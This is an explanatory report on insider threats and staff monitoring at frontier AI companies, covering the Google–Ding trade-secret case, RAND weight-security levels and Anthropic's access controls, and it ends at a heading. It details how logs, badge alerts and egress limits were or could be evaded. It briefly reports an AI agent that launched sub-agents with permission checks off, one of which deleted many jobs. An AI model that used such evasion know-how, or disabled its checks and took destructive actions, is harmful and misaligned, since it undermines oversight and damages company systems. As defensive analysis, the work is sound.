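# Monitoring staff and limiting insider access at frontier AI companies

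## What staff at an AI company can reach and how they can be watched

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. An insider is anyone with authorised access to such a company's premises, data or systems, whether an employee, a contractor, an executive or a supplier. Because insiders can steal, leak or misuse what the company holds, companies run insider-risk programmes, which combine people, rules and tools to prevent, detect and investigate harm by insiders.

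Insiders do not need to break in, which gives them a large advantage over outside attackers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out that they start with valid credentials and already know the systems. Broadly, a company can either limit what each person can reach, following the rule of least privilege (each person gets only the access their present task needs), or watch what people do with the access they have.

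### What an insider can reach

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves, and whoever copies them can run the model. RAND, an American research institute, calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, the security researcher Sella Nevo explains that their loss is hard to contain because a company cannot monitor a copy running on someone else's machines, as it normally monitors customers' use. The refusals trained into the model offer little protection, since a thief can remove them with further training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the thief also escapes the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that give a company reason to be careful.

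Insider access is riskier when it includes unreleased models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies use their strongest models internally for weeks or months before any release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Some staff also work with versions that lack the usual safety filters, so a thief who took one would have few safeguards left to remove.

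Training code and research methods tell a rival how to build a model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that they could let others train powerful models with fewer resources, and says their security is probably more neglected than that of weights. They are hard to protect partly because they can be so small. Weights can run to terabytes, but a research insight may fit in a paragraph or in somebody's memory, and no software will record it leaving. Companies also have a legal reason to protect this information, because it counts as a trade secret only if its holder takes reasonable precautions to keep it secret, as *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.

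Most of OpenAI's code sat in one shared repository, so anyone with access to it could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own job, according to five people quoted anonymously in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The repository's complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) can now search it. OpenAI responds that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain model weights.

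An insider with access to the code could also damage it. Delaney and colleagues describe a scenario in which someone poisons training data or corrupts the training code, with effects that pass into later models and are hard to detect.

Live systems are the machines that train models and serve them to users, together with the tools that run on them. An insider can do harm here without copying anything, for instance by using a powerful model for a cyberattack or for work on a biological weapon. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) summarises a milder case from April 2026, in which contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key for sending requests to Anthropic's models. The key gave access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon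 filters off* reports that the model ran without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took weights or customer data.

Business plans include launch dates, financing, negotiations and executives' travel. A competitor could use them to move first, and a foreign government could use them to work out whom to approach. US prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer used a staff AI tool to find out which of the company's officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The allegation is part of the case of the recording device found at OpenAI, discussed below.

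### Kinds of insider

The US government's definition of insider risk, which Apollo Research quotes, covers a person who uses authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly" to do harm, so it includes people with very little in common.

Some staff steal for gain, taking something with a market value, often to a new employer or a company of their own. In 2019, for example, former Tesla engineers were accused of taking the code for Tesla's driver-assistance system to a Chinese company. Others may act only because a foreign state has leverage over them, perhaps through relatives, debts or a threat. Before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it warned investors that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

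The same filing says the company has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". Such an impostor is hostile from the first day and may never have been to the office. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes North Korean operatives who got American IT jobs using stolen identities and AI-generated pictures. Some ran "laptop farms", where a helper keeps the employers' laptops switched on at an address in the United States. An ordinary commercial background check covers criminal records and past employment, so a check on a stolen identity may only confirm that its real owner has a clean record.

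Staff can cause harm through carelessness, without any motive. One Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company was not logging, gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff learned of the agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but according to ai.rud.is, the company has no monitoring record to confirm this. Calling the employee careless may be unfair, since nobody had revisited the instructions that caused the problem.

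Finally, a whistleblower is a worker who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger, inside or outside the company. Even before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, OpenAI staff raised concerns about lax security with its leaders and board, according to the people AsiaOne quotes. A whistleblower who wants to be believed may also copy documents as proof. This leaves the same trace as theft, because monitoring tools record what an account did but not why.

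### From a log entry to an investigator

The basic record is the access log, which automatically records each time an account opens, copies or changes something. Endpoint detection and response software on staff laptops records which programs start, which files appear and what someone plugs in. Data-loss prevention software looks for sensitive files being copied or sent where they should not go. Behaviour analytics software learns a person's usual activity and raises an alert when it changes. Door readers record whose badge opened which door and when, and cameras show who was actually there.

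Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, providers of the most advanced models should use endpoint or intrusion detection and have a security team respond to alerts, according to Security Management's *EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers*.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer's account downloads an archive of training code from an internal repository to a company laptop late at night. The repository logs the account, file, file size, time, device and network address. Nobody reads the log entry, because a large company's systems produce far too many. Ten minutes later, software on the laptop records the browser uploading a file of the same size to a personal storage account.

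When an employee tries to upload a file, data-loss prevention software compares the file with a list of sensitive material and the destination with a list of approved ones. It may identify a sensitive file by a label, by words inside it, or by a short code computed from its contents. That code stays the same if the file is renamed but changes if it is encrypted, in which case an unapproved destination is the main clue left. Depending on its settings, the software either blocks the upload or allows it and flags it.

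Both records flow into a central system that pools logs from the whole company, where behaviour analytics compares the night's activity with the engineer's past. A simple version subtracts the person's daily average from the day's count and divides the result by their usual day-to-day spread. Suppose the engineer downloads 20 files on a typical day, give or take 10. A day with 120 downloads scores (120 − 20) / 10 = 10, which would trigger an alert in a system that flags scores above 3. But one extra archive on a typical day brings the total to 21 and the score to only 0.1. Mimecast, a security vendor, similarly says that an employee can take an AI model with a single download from a repository they are allowed to use, while older tools look for mass exports. Mimecast has a commercial interest in this claim, but the calculation supports it. To catch the archive, the system has to consider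 its size, the time of the download and, above all, the destination.

When an alert reaches an analyst, the analyst first looks for an innocent explanation, such as an approved transfer, a new assignment or a night on call. If there isn't one, the case goes to an investigator. 虎嗅网's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) describes an OpenAI advert for such a job. The investigator would draw on logs, digital forensics, access records, public information and interviews with the people involved, work with the personnel, legal and IT departments, and bring in the police if necessary. The advert asks for at least eight years' experience and a US government security clearance, and offers a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000.

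Door and camera records matter most at this late stage, because a log ties an act to an account that somebody else may have been using. A badge record shows that the engineer's badge was in the building, and video can show whether the engineer was holding it.

AI models now do some of the monitoring. In a 2025 statement on security, OpenAI promised "explicit and continuous oversight" of everyone with access to its systems and models, including through new uses of its own models. Anthropic uses models to review the work that its AI agents do inside the company. The review is meant to catch misbehaviour by the agents, but much of what the models read is also a record of an employee's work. In August 2026 figures reproduced by ai.rud.is, coverage ranged from every exchange in one common category to 0.02 per cent of exchanges in the leftover category. A second stage filtered out false positives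 and passed about 50 cases a week to human researchers. At the end of that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced an extension of the review to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

### Three uses of biometrics

A biometric system measures a bodily trait, but what it does with the measurement can differ a great deal.

Biometric verification checks that a person is who they claim to be. An employee presents a badge or types a name, then puts a finger on a reader, and the system compares the print only with the one stored for that name. The employee knows the check is happening. Futurism, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI's offices have fingerprint readers. These control access in this general way.

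A system can pick a person out of a crowd without anyone first saying who they are. It compares a face captured by a camera with every face on file, so the people in view need not do anything or even know. The chance of a false match rises with the number of comparisons. Suppose a system wrongly matches two different people once in 10,000 comparisons. An impostor at a fingerprint door that makes a single comparison would have a 0.01 per cent chance of getting in. If the system instead compares a stranger's face with 5,000 stored ones, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^5000, or about 39 per cent.

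Some software uses a person's face, voice or eye movements to estimate whether they are angry, bored or looking away from the screen. These estimates are harder to check than a fingerprint match. A company can confirm whose finger it is, but nobody has a stored record of what boredom looks like in a particular engineer, and a frown may mean concentration. A worker can correct a wrong identity by producing a passport, but it is not clear what document would disprove a finding of inattention. The law also distinguishes between identifying workers and inferring their mood or attention, as the section on biometric and electronic monitoring explains.

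### Three purposes of monitoring

A company can use the same keystroke data for security or to manage performance. Security monitoring looks for rare events. Most of the data it gathers is of no interest, and in a well-run programme no human ever sees it. Performance monitoring tracks everyone's ordinary work, such as hours at the keyboard, tasks finished and pauses. A manager reads the results, which can affect an employee's pay or lead to dismissal even if no one has broken a rule.

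Collecting data to train AI is the newest of the three purposes. The company wants many recordings of normal, competent work so that a model can learn to do it. The worker is not under suspicion, and no one needs to judge them. But they may be helping to build their own replacement, and it is hard to remove what a model has already learned.

Monitoring for security and monitoring for productivity can use the same software, so they differ in who may read the records, how long the company keeps them and what it may do with them. An employee who accepts laptop monitoring to protect model weights from theft has not agreed to a productivity score. Much of the argument over Meta's recording of keystrokes and screens is about why the company monitored people and whether it kept to that purpose. The same is true of the argument over tracking data workers, the people, often freelancers, who write,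 label or record material for training AI.

### What the companies have disclosed

Little public information exists about what staff at AI companies can reach or how they are watched, and there is a good reason for some of this secrecy. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies report their insider defences to regulators in a confidential annex, because a published description could guide a malicious insider. The secrecy also means that staff may not know how their employer watches them.

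Anthropic has published the most detail. In its February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it listed ten controls protecting its model weights, including central logging with automatic anomaly detection (a later section covers all ten). It also conceded that these controls were not built to stop "sophisticated insiders", by which it means people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process weights. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it runs insider-risk monitoring, but Constantin's summary of that article gives no details.

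OpenAI's own statements are broader. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* commits it to screening employees and contractors, logging access to unreleased weights and "internal monitoring for anomalous activity", but doesn't explain what counts as anomalous. OpenAI had earlier said that its research security included detection controls it chose not to disclose, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. In August 2026 it said it was expanding its security logging and cutting back standing privileges, meaning access that stays open when nobody needs it, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The details about the fingerprint readers, the turnstiles, the walled-off areas and the wide view of the shared code come from the press, and several of them rest on unnamed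 sources.

The recruitment-data firm Revelio Labs, whose figures 虎嗅网 cites, counted 33 insider-risk job postings at Anthropic in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and 22 at OpenAI, up from 9. The postings show that both companies are hiring people to watch for insider threats, but not how much staff activity those people see.

The Financial Times reported that Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park, California, that other staff cannot enter, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Even less seems to be public about routine monitoring at xAI and Google, though some details of Google's emerged when prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI files.

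## The theft of AI files from Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, spent almost a year copying confidential files about the company's AI data centres to a personal account. Google's systems logged the uploads, but the company did not discover them until late December 2023, after Ding had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. The judge later threw out the espionage convictions, and Ding is appealing against the rest.

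### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps graphics chips run efficiently in its supercomputing data centres, so he had legitimate access to confidential documents about them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he made the first upload on 21 May 2022. About three weeks later, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed him about an offer to become its chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (then about $14,800). Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and met investors there to raise money for Rongshu.

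The main series of uploads ended on 2 May 2023. By the end of that month Ding had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company. In November he pitched Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing. Days later he sent colleagues a document containing the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", which referred to Google's computing platform.

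The stolen trade secrets concerned the machines that train AI models, not model weights. They covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built from purchased graphics chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom network card.

The number of files grew as the case went on. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), which led to Ding's arrest that March, cited more than 500 files and charged him with four counts of theft. The 2025 version cited more than 1,000 files and charged him with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reports that by the trial, prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. They argued, however, that only 105 of the documents contained trade secrets. The "more than two thousand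 pages" mentioned in some official statements seems to refer to those 105.

### What the logs recorded and what Google noticed

Google had most of the tools described in the previous section. Data-loss prevention software monitored certain transfers, and network logs recorded uploads to online storage. Google collected badge times, login addresses and sign-in records in a central database, which software and analysts checked for signs of trouble. It also automatically restricted network access for staff travelling to China.

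When Google searched Ding's network history, it found uploads going back 19 months. Those records had not led anyone to him earlier. Ding had turned the material into new documents before uploading it, which prosecutors say helped him avoid immediate detection. His pace may also have helped, because 1,255 documents over 346 days is an average of fewer than four a day, which would be unlikely to trigger a system that counts files. However, he uploaded in bouts, so some days must have been busier. Opening the documents would not have looked odd, because his job gave him access to them. A file log also could not show that he had been offered a second job.

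Google did catch a later upload. On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding sent more files to a second personal account, and within six days a Google investigator was questioning him. Ding said that he had wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He then signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted everything from his job, but he did not mention the earlier files. Six days later he booked the flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned.

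Google discovered the theft after learning, on about 29 December, that Ding had pitched Zhisuan at the Beijing conference as its chief executive. It suspended his access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his history. The logs were excellent for reconstructing the theft, but Google had not come to suspect him through them.

The three weeks between the interview and the search gave Ding time to download the stolen secrets to his own computer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he did so less than two weeks before he resigned. He had already signed the statement saying he had deleted everything. A search on 8 December could not have undone the original copying, but it would probably have shown Google that the statement was false.

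When someone leaves, a company will typically close their accounts, collect their devices, review their recent transfers and ask them to sign a statement that they have kept nothing. Ding's case suggests that the review should come before the signing and cover a long period. His main series of uploads ended almost eight months before he resigned, so a check of his last three months would have missed it. The statement is still useful because a company cannot normally search a former employee's home or private accounts. The FBI needed warrants to seize Ding's devices and open the two accounts in January 2024.

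### A badge is not a person

On 4, 6 and 8 December 2023, Google's door system recorded scans of Ding's badge at the entrance to his American office while he was in China. Camera footage showed another employee scanning the badge, and that employee told Google that Ding had requested the scans so that he would appear to be at work. Ding signed the deletion statement on 8 December, the day of the last scan.

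Google had an alert, called an "Impossible Location Signal", for when an employee's account logged in from one place and their badge opened a door in another. The alert did not show which of the two was with the employee. If there was no login to compare, a borrowed badge looked the same as the employee coming to the office. The indictment does not mention the alert going off for Ding.

Camera footage showed that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge for him, but investigators reviewed it only at the end of the month. A fingerprint reader, like the ones at OpenAI described in a later section, would probably have stopped the colleague immediately. It would not have prevented the copying, because Ding used his own work laptop and access that Google had given him.

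### What prosecutors had to prove

To prove theft of trade secrets, prosecutors must show that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant knowingly took or copied it without authorisation. They must also show that he meant someone other than the owner to profit from it, and that he intended the theft to harm the owner or knew that it would. Ding's lawyer told the jury that "he never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", but unauthorised copying with the required intent is enough. The maximum sentence is ten years for each count.

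Economic espionage carries up to 15 years per count and requires a different intent. The defendant must intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one. Ding argued before the trial that the charge could not apply to him because no government had sponsored the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the law does not require sponsorship, Courthouse News reported. But at the time he also called it "dubious" that Ding was trying to benefit China and not himself, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding* (2024).

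Prosecutors relied on what Ding wrote in late 2023. He circulated a presentation that cited Chinese government AI policies, and in his application to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai he promised to help China reach an international level of computing power. A Zhisuan memo also proposed selling to government agencies and universities. The jury deliberated for three hours before convicting him on all fourteen counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The FBI called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

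It lasted less than seven months. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* explains that the dates troubled Judge Chhabria. The theft was complete by spring 2023, but the evidence of Ding's interest in Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. Prosecutors replied that a jury could infer he had planned it from the start. They also argued that the December download was part of the same crime, but the judge doubted that moving files Ding had already stolen counted as theft.

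On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government links, according to the ruling quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The evidence suggested only that Ding had later formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The theft convictions stood. In June, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) had reported that the judge saw "overwhelming evidence" Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. On those findings, Ding was an insider who stole for gain, and screening for ties to a foreign government (covered in a later section) might well have found nothing.

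On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a fine of $2,500, but *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) reports $25,000. The U.S. Department of Justice announced a much longer sentence, 46 months, for Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took more than 3,600 files from a California company. Gong pleaded guilty to a single count, but the secrets he took included technology for detecting nuclear missile launches.

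In October the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up investor MiraclePlus and on three entities connected with MiraclePlus. Americans may no longer buy significant stakes in them or their bonds. The sanctions do not depend on the espionage counts, because the law used to impose them concerns significant theft of trade secrets. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) says Ding was convicted of economic espionage and does not mention the acquittal two months earlier.

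### Reasonable measures

Ding's lawyers also argued that the documents were not trade secrets, because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that they told the jury more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents. Some carried no confidentiality notice, and patents had already made some of the information public. One lawyer said of Google's confidentiality labels that "no one seemed to know what the system was."

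In the indictment, prosecutors cited Google's guards, cameras, badge readers, logging, confidentiality agreements and staff training. They also said Google restricted the secrets to employees whose duties related to them, which is hard to reconcile with 160,000 people having access. The jury still convicted on every count, so a company's security measures evidently need not be perfect for a conviction.

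A company would be unwise to rely on that. If documents are open to people who don't need them, the next defendant can argue that the company didn't do enough to guard its secrets, and OpenAI's widely shared code repository could invite the same argument. This is a strong legal reason to apply least privilege and keep access logs. Logs can help to catch a thief and later help to prove that the company guarded its secrets. Google's record of Ding's uploads could count as a protective measure in court even though it had led nobody to him for 19 months.

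Trade-secret law also gives companies no reason to stop at any particular amount of monitoring, so any limit has to come from elsewhere, mainly privacy and labour law. Ding's lawyer saw a danger here too, accusing Google and the prosecutors of turning employee rules into criminal law and telling the jury that being a bad employee "is not a crime" (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026).

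### Suing people who leave

A company can also sue. In California it has few other ways to object when an engineer joins a rival, because state law voids most noncompete agreements. The best-known case in AI concerns Anthony Levandowski, an engineer Uber recruited after he left Google's self-driving car project. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, sued Uber in 2017, alleging that Uber had profited from secrets Levandowski stole.

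The two companies settled during the trial, so no jury decided the claim. The judge in the civil suit had recommended a criminal investigation. Levandowski pleaded guilty, went bankrupt and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, according to Fortune's *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google* (2020). President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

Winning such a suit can be difficult. Comet, which makes components used to manufacture chips, won $40 million from its competitor XP Power, along with more than $17 million in legal fees and a ban on XP's use of the disputed secrets. An appeals court then ordered a new trial because the judge had wrongly told the jury that XP had to disprove an essential part of Comet's claim, according to the ruling reproduced in a filing at the U.S. Supreme Court (2026). Keeping the burden of proof on the company that sues also protects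 people who change jobs, since they would otherwise have to prove that they took nothing secret.

Even so, few engineers could pay legal bills on that scale, and a rival may prefer a candidate whose former employer won't sue. A suit also comes late, as Waymo's did, about a year after Uber hired Levandowski. An American judgment would also be hard to enforce against a start-up in Shanghai.

Lawsuits work best when an engineer has copied files, because a court can order the files returned and still let the engineer take the new job. Ding's lawyers portrayed him as an ordinary Silicon Valley engineer preparing to start a company, with personal notes to help him remember his work, according to The Wire China. The jury did not believe this, given the 1,255 documents in his account. A case is much harder when an engineer leaves with one valuable research idea in their head, because a court could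 protect that idea only by restricting what the engineer works on next. Such a restriction comes close to the ban on joining a competitor that California refuses to enforce.

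## RAND's security levels and Anthropic's limits on access to model weights

Linwei Ding could copy Google's files because his job gave him access to them. Access to model weights is easier to restrict, since thousands of people at a company may use a model but very few need to read or copy the numbers inside it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) set out five levels of security for weights, SL1 to SL5, which AI companies have since referred to in their own policies.

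### The five levels

Weights are a tempting target partly because they cost far more to make than to use. RAND cited estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief could run a stolen model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. Some of these rely on people, such as bribing or threatening an employee or getting a spy hired. The researchers estimated which attackers could carry out each kind of theft, and generally put a defence in the lowest security level where a company would need it. Each level also includes the defences of the levels below.

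| Level | Attackers a company should be able to stop | Main measures on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access depends on a person's role; a log shows which account opened the weights and when |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops; staff use physical security keys; nobody can edit the log |
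| SL3 | Criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only through restricted tools; few people have access, and none permanently; the company screens those people every six months |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Even two people together cannot reach the machines without further approval; the company monitors those with direct access and sometimes tests staff integrity |
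| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works with the system alone; several people must approve any data that leaves the isolated network |

SL2 does not cover insider threats, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. RAND adds them at SL3, together with criminal gangs, because a solid defence against either requires a similar investment.

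At SL3, RAND would set three caps on access to the weights. At most 100 people could run their own code on them, with a limit on how much data comes out. At most 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies. To deter theft, the company would also tell staff that it monitors their interactions with the weights, and it would encourage them to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Department of Defense finding that in almost 40 per cent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That figure doesn't measure how often similar behaviour turns out to be innocent.

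Some SL4 measures apply to the people in charge. Staff would know how to go to the FBI if they suspected a senior official, the company would vet its investors, and the security team could veto product decisions.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. It also described its lists as benchmarks to help security teams, not a compliance standard.

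Others have since tried to turn the top level, SL5, into a standard. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) adapts a US government catalogue of security controls to AI companies and aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first version has 43 controls and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which companies must plan years ahead.

### One request for access

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is the fullest account of a company attempting something similar. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's own set of protections and differs from RAND's SL3. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological or similar weapons. The security part of ASL-3 added more than 100 new controls.

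Two-party authorisation is the control that most directly affects staff. It prevents anyone from performing a sensitive action without a second person's approval. Suppose an engineer needs to find out why a stored copy of a model has become corrupted. The engineer signs in with a physical security key, which an outsider who had stolen only the password would not have, and gives a reason for needing the weights. A second person must then approve the request. Anthropic requires this approval at the time of the request, so permission granted earlier does not count.

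If the second person agrees, the system grants temporary access. In a 2024 plan for these controls, Anthropic said this access should include only the permissions the task needs. The system logs the access while the engineer works. Under RAND's rules, staff could not alter the log, and the engineer would have to use the security key again after about a minute. Access closes automatically when the time runs out, and an engineer who hasn't finished must make a new request. Anthropic's account doesn't specify how long access lasts or who may approve it.

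Automatic expiry removes old permissions that people forget to revoke when someone changes jobs. It also makes monitoring easier because, if nobody has standing access, any attempt to open the weights without a current approval deserves attention, whoever makes it.

Two-party authorisation depends on the person who approves the request. One of Ding's colleagues scanned Ding's badge for him when he asked, and a colleague might approve a plausible request just as readily. The control is more reliable against an outsider who has taken over one employee's account, which is the benefit Anthropic claims for it. Staff must also be unable to bypass it, and RAND warns of software with an override or a second route to the same files. Anthropic included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work it still had to do.

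Anthropic's devices run only software on an approved list, which helps keep out malicious programs but does little to stop an insider from copying files with an approved web browser. Anthropic also requires extra reviews for some changes to the code that protects the model weights, because someone who could secretly rewrite the access system would not need anyone's approval to reach them. Claude, the company's AI model, helps review routine changes.

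### Which insiders the standard covers

The ASL-3 standard lists "internal employees" among the attackers Anthropic should be able to stop, but a footnote excludes those best placed to steal weights. The standard covers "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have that access or can request it, and insiders working for or under pressure from a foreign state. The engineer in the example above would count as sophisticated even with no special skill at stealing.

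Until 14 May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the new wording a "minor revision". The company activated the standard later that month, so it did not have to show that it could stop any of the newly excluded people.

The reasons appear in the change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The company was worried that large numbers of people might get a model without safeguards and use it to make weapons. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that reliably gets around its safeguards, than through theft of the weights. It also thought employees added little to the risk, because few of them could steal the weights. Anthropic's other concern at this level was AI that speeds up AI research, where it feared sabotage by the AI systems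 themselves more than stolen weights.

The argument about numbers is weaker than it looks, because having few potential thieves makes a theft less likely but does not limit the harm if one happens. A single employee could publish the weights and give everyone a model without safeguards, and the company could not fix that as it can fix a jailbreak. The argument is stronger for a thief who keeps the copy or sells it to a single buyer. In any case, the exclusion leaves ASL-3 short of RAND's SL3, which covers disgruntled employees whether or not they have access to the weights.

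In version 3.4, in force from July 2026, Anthropic promises to keep or improve the ASL-3 protections. It also recommends much stricter measures for the whole industry once AI can replace a company's researchers or roughly double the pace of AI progress. At that point, a company should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Its controls would have to apply to everyone, including the chief executive, and its security would probably need to be around SL4.

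Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic thinks some commitments make sense only if its competitors match them, because otherwise it might fall behind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the mention of SL4 and of chief executives, but thought Anthropic should probably be trying very hard to do at least what it wants to be required of everyone.

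OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published less than Anthropic about how staff get access to weights. OpenAI said in 2024 that more than one person had to approve access to stored research weights. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* used RAND's scale to recommend security around SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and around SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research.

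### How long a theft would take

An egress limit caps or blocks data leaving a protected network. It relies on a model's weights being far larger than the text the model produces. Anthropic called this its more experimental control and described the 2025 version as preliminary. It expected to reach limits low enough to make theft very difficult, but only "over time".

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, it takes 8,000 seconds to leave, or about 2.2 hours. The same calculation for slower connections and smaller files gives the following times:

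| Connection speed | 1 terabyte | 250 gigabytes | 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days | 9.3 days |

The smaller sizes matter because a thief can compress the weights before sending them. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 reduces 1 terabyte to 250 gigabytes, and RAND notes that such copies still perform decently. A thief may also need only part of a model. Many models consist of sections that handle different inputs, and RAND thinks a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size, which cuts a 93-day transfer to about nine days.

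An egress limit gives investigators more time, but even 93 days helps only if someone at the company checks the alerts and notices the theft in that time. Google didn't find Ding's uploads until 19 months after they began.

Legitimate traffic makes a low bandwidth limit hard to keep. At roughly four bytes per token, a connection of 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens a second, so a service producing a million tokens a second would need 32 megabits per second. A thief who took over that whole connection could remove 1 terabyte in less than three days, but customers would soon complain. The thief would more likely use spare capacity, which would be slower but harder to notice. Sending a new model to another data centre is a particular problem because it looks just like a theft. RAND proposes that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy.

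Limits on how much each person can take out are not enough either. In one example, RAND suggests allowing each approved researcher 1 gigabyte a month, with at most 50 accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to remove 1 terabyte, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in 20 months, or take a compressed 100-gigabyte version in two months. RAND also suggests a total limit of less than 1 per cent of the weights per year, which would prevent this. For a 1-terabyte model, however, the two limits conflict, because a single researcher's allowance of 12 gigabytes a year is more than 1 per cent of the weights.

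Slowing the data centre's connection does not stop someone from copying the weights onto a drive. Copying the whole terabyte would take about 17 minutes on a drive that writes 1 gigabyte per second. At SL4, RAND recommends that companies remove USB ports or seal them with glue, ban phones and laptops near the machines, and guard every entrance. A slower connection also would not protect copies stored outside the data centre. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that researchers at AI companies sometimes still keep weights on their laptops.

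### The cost to research

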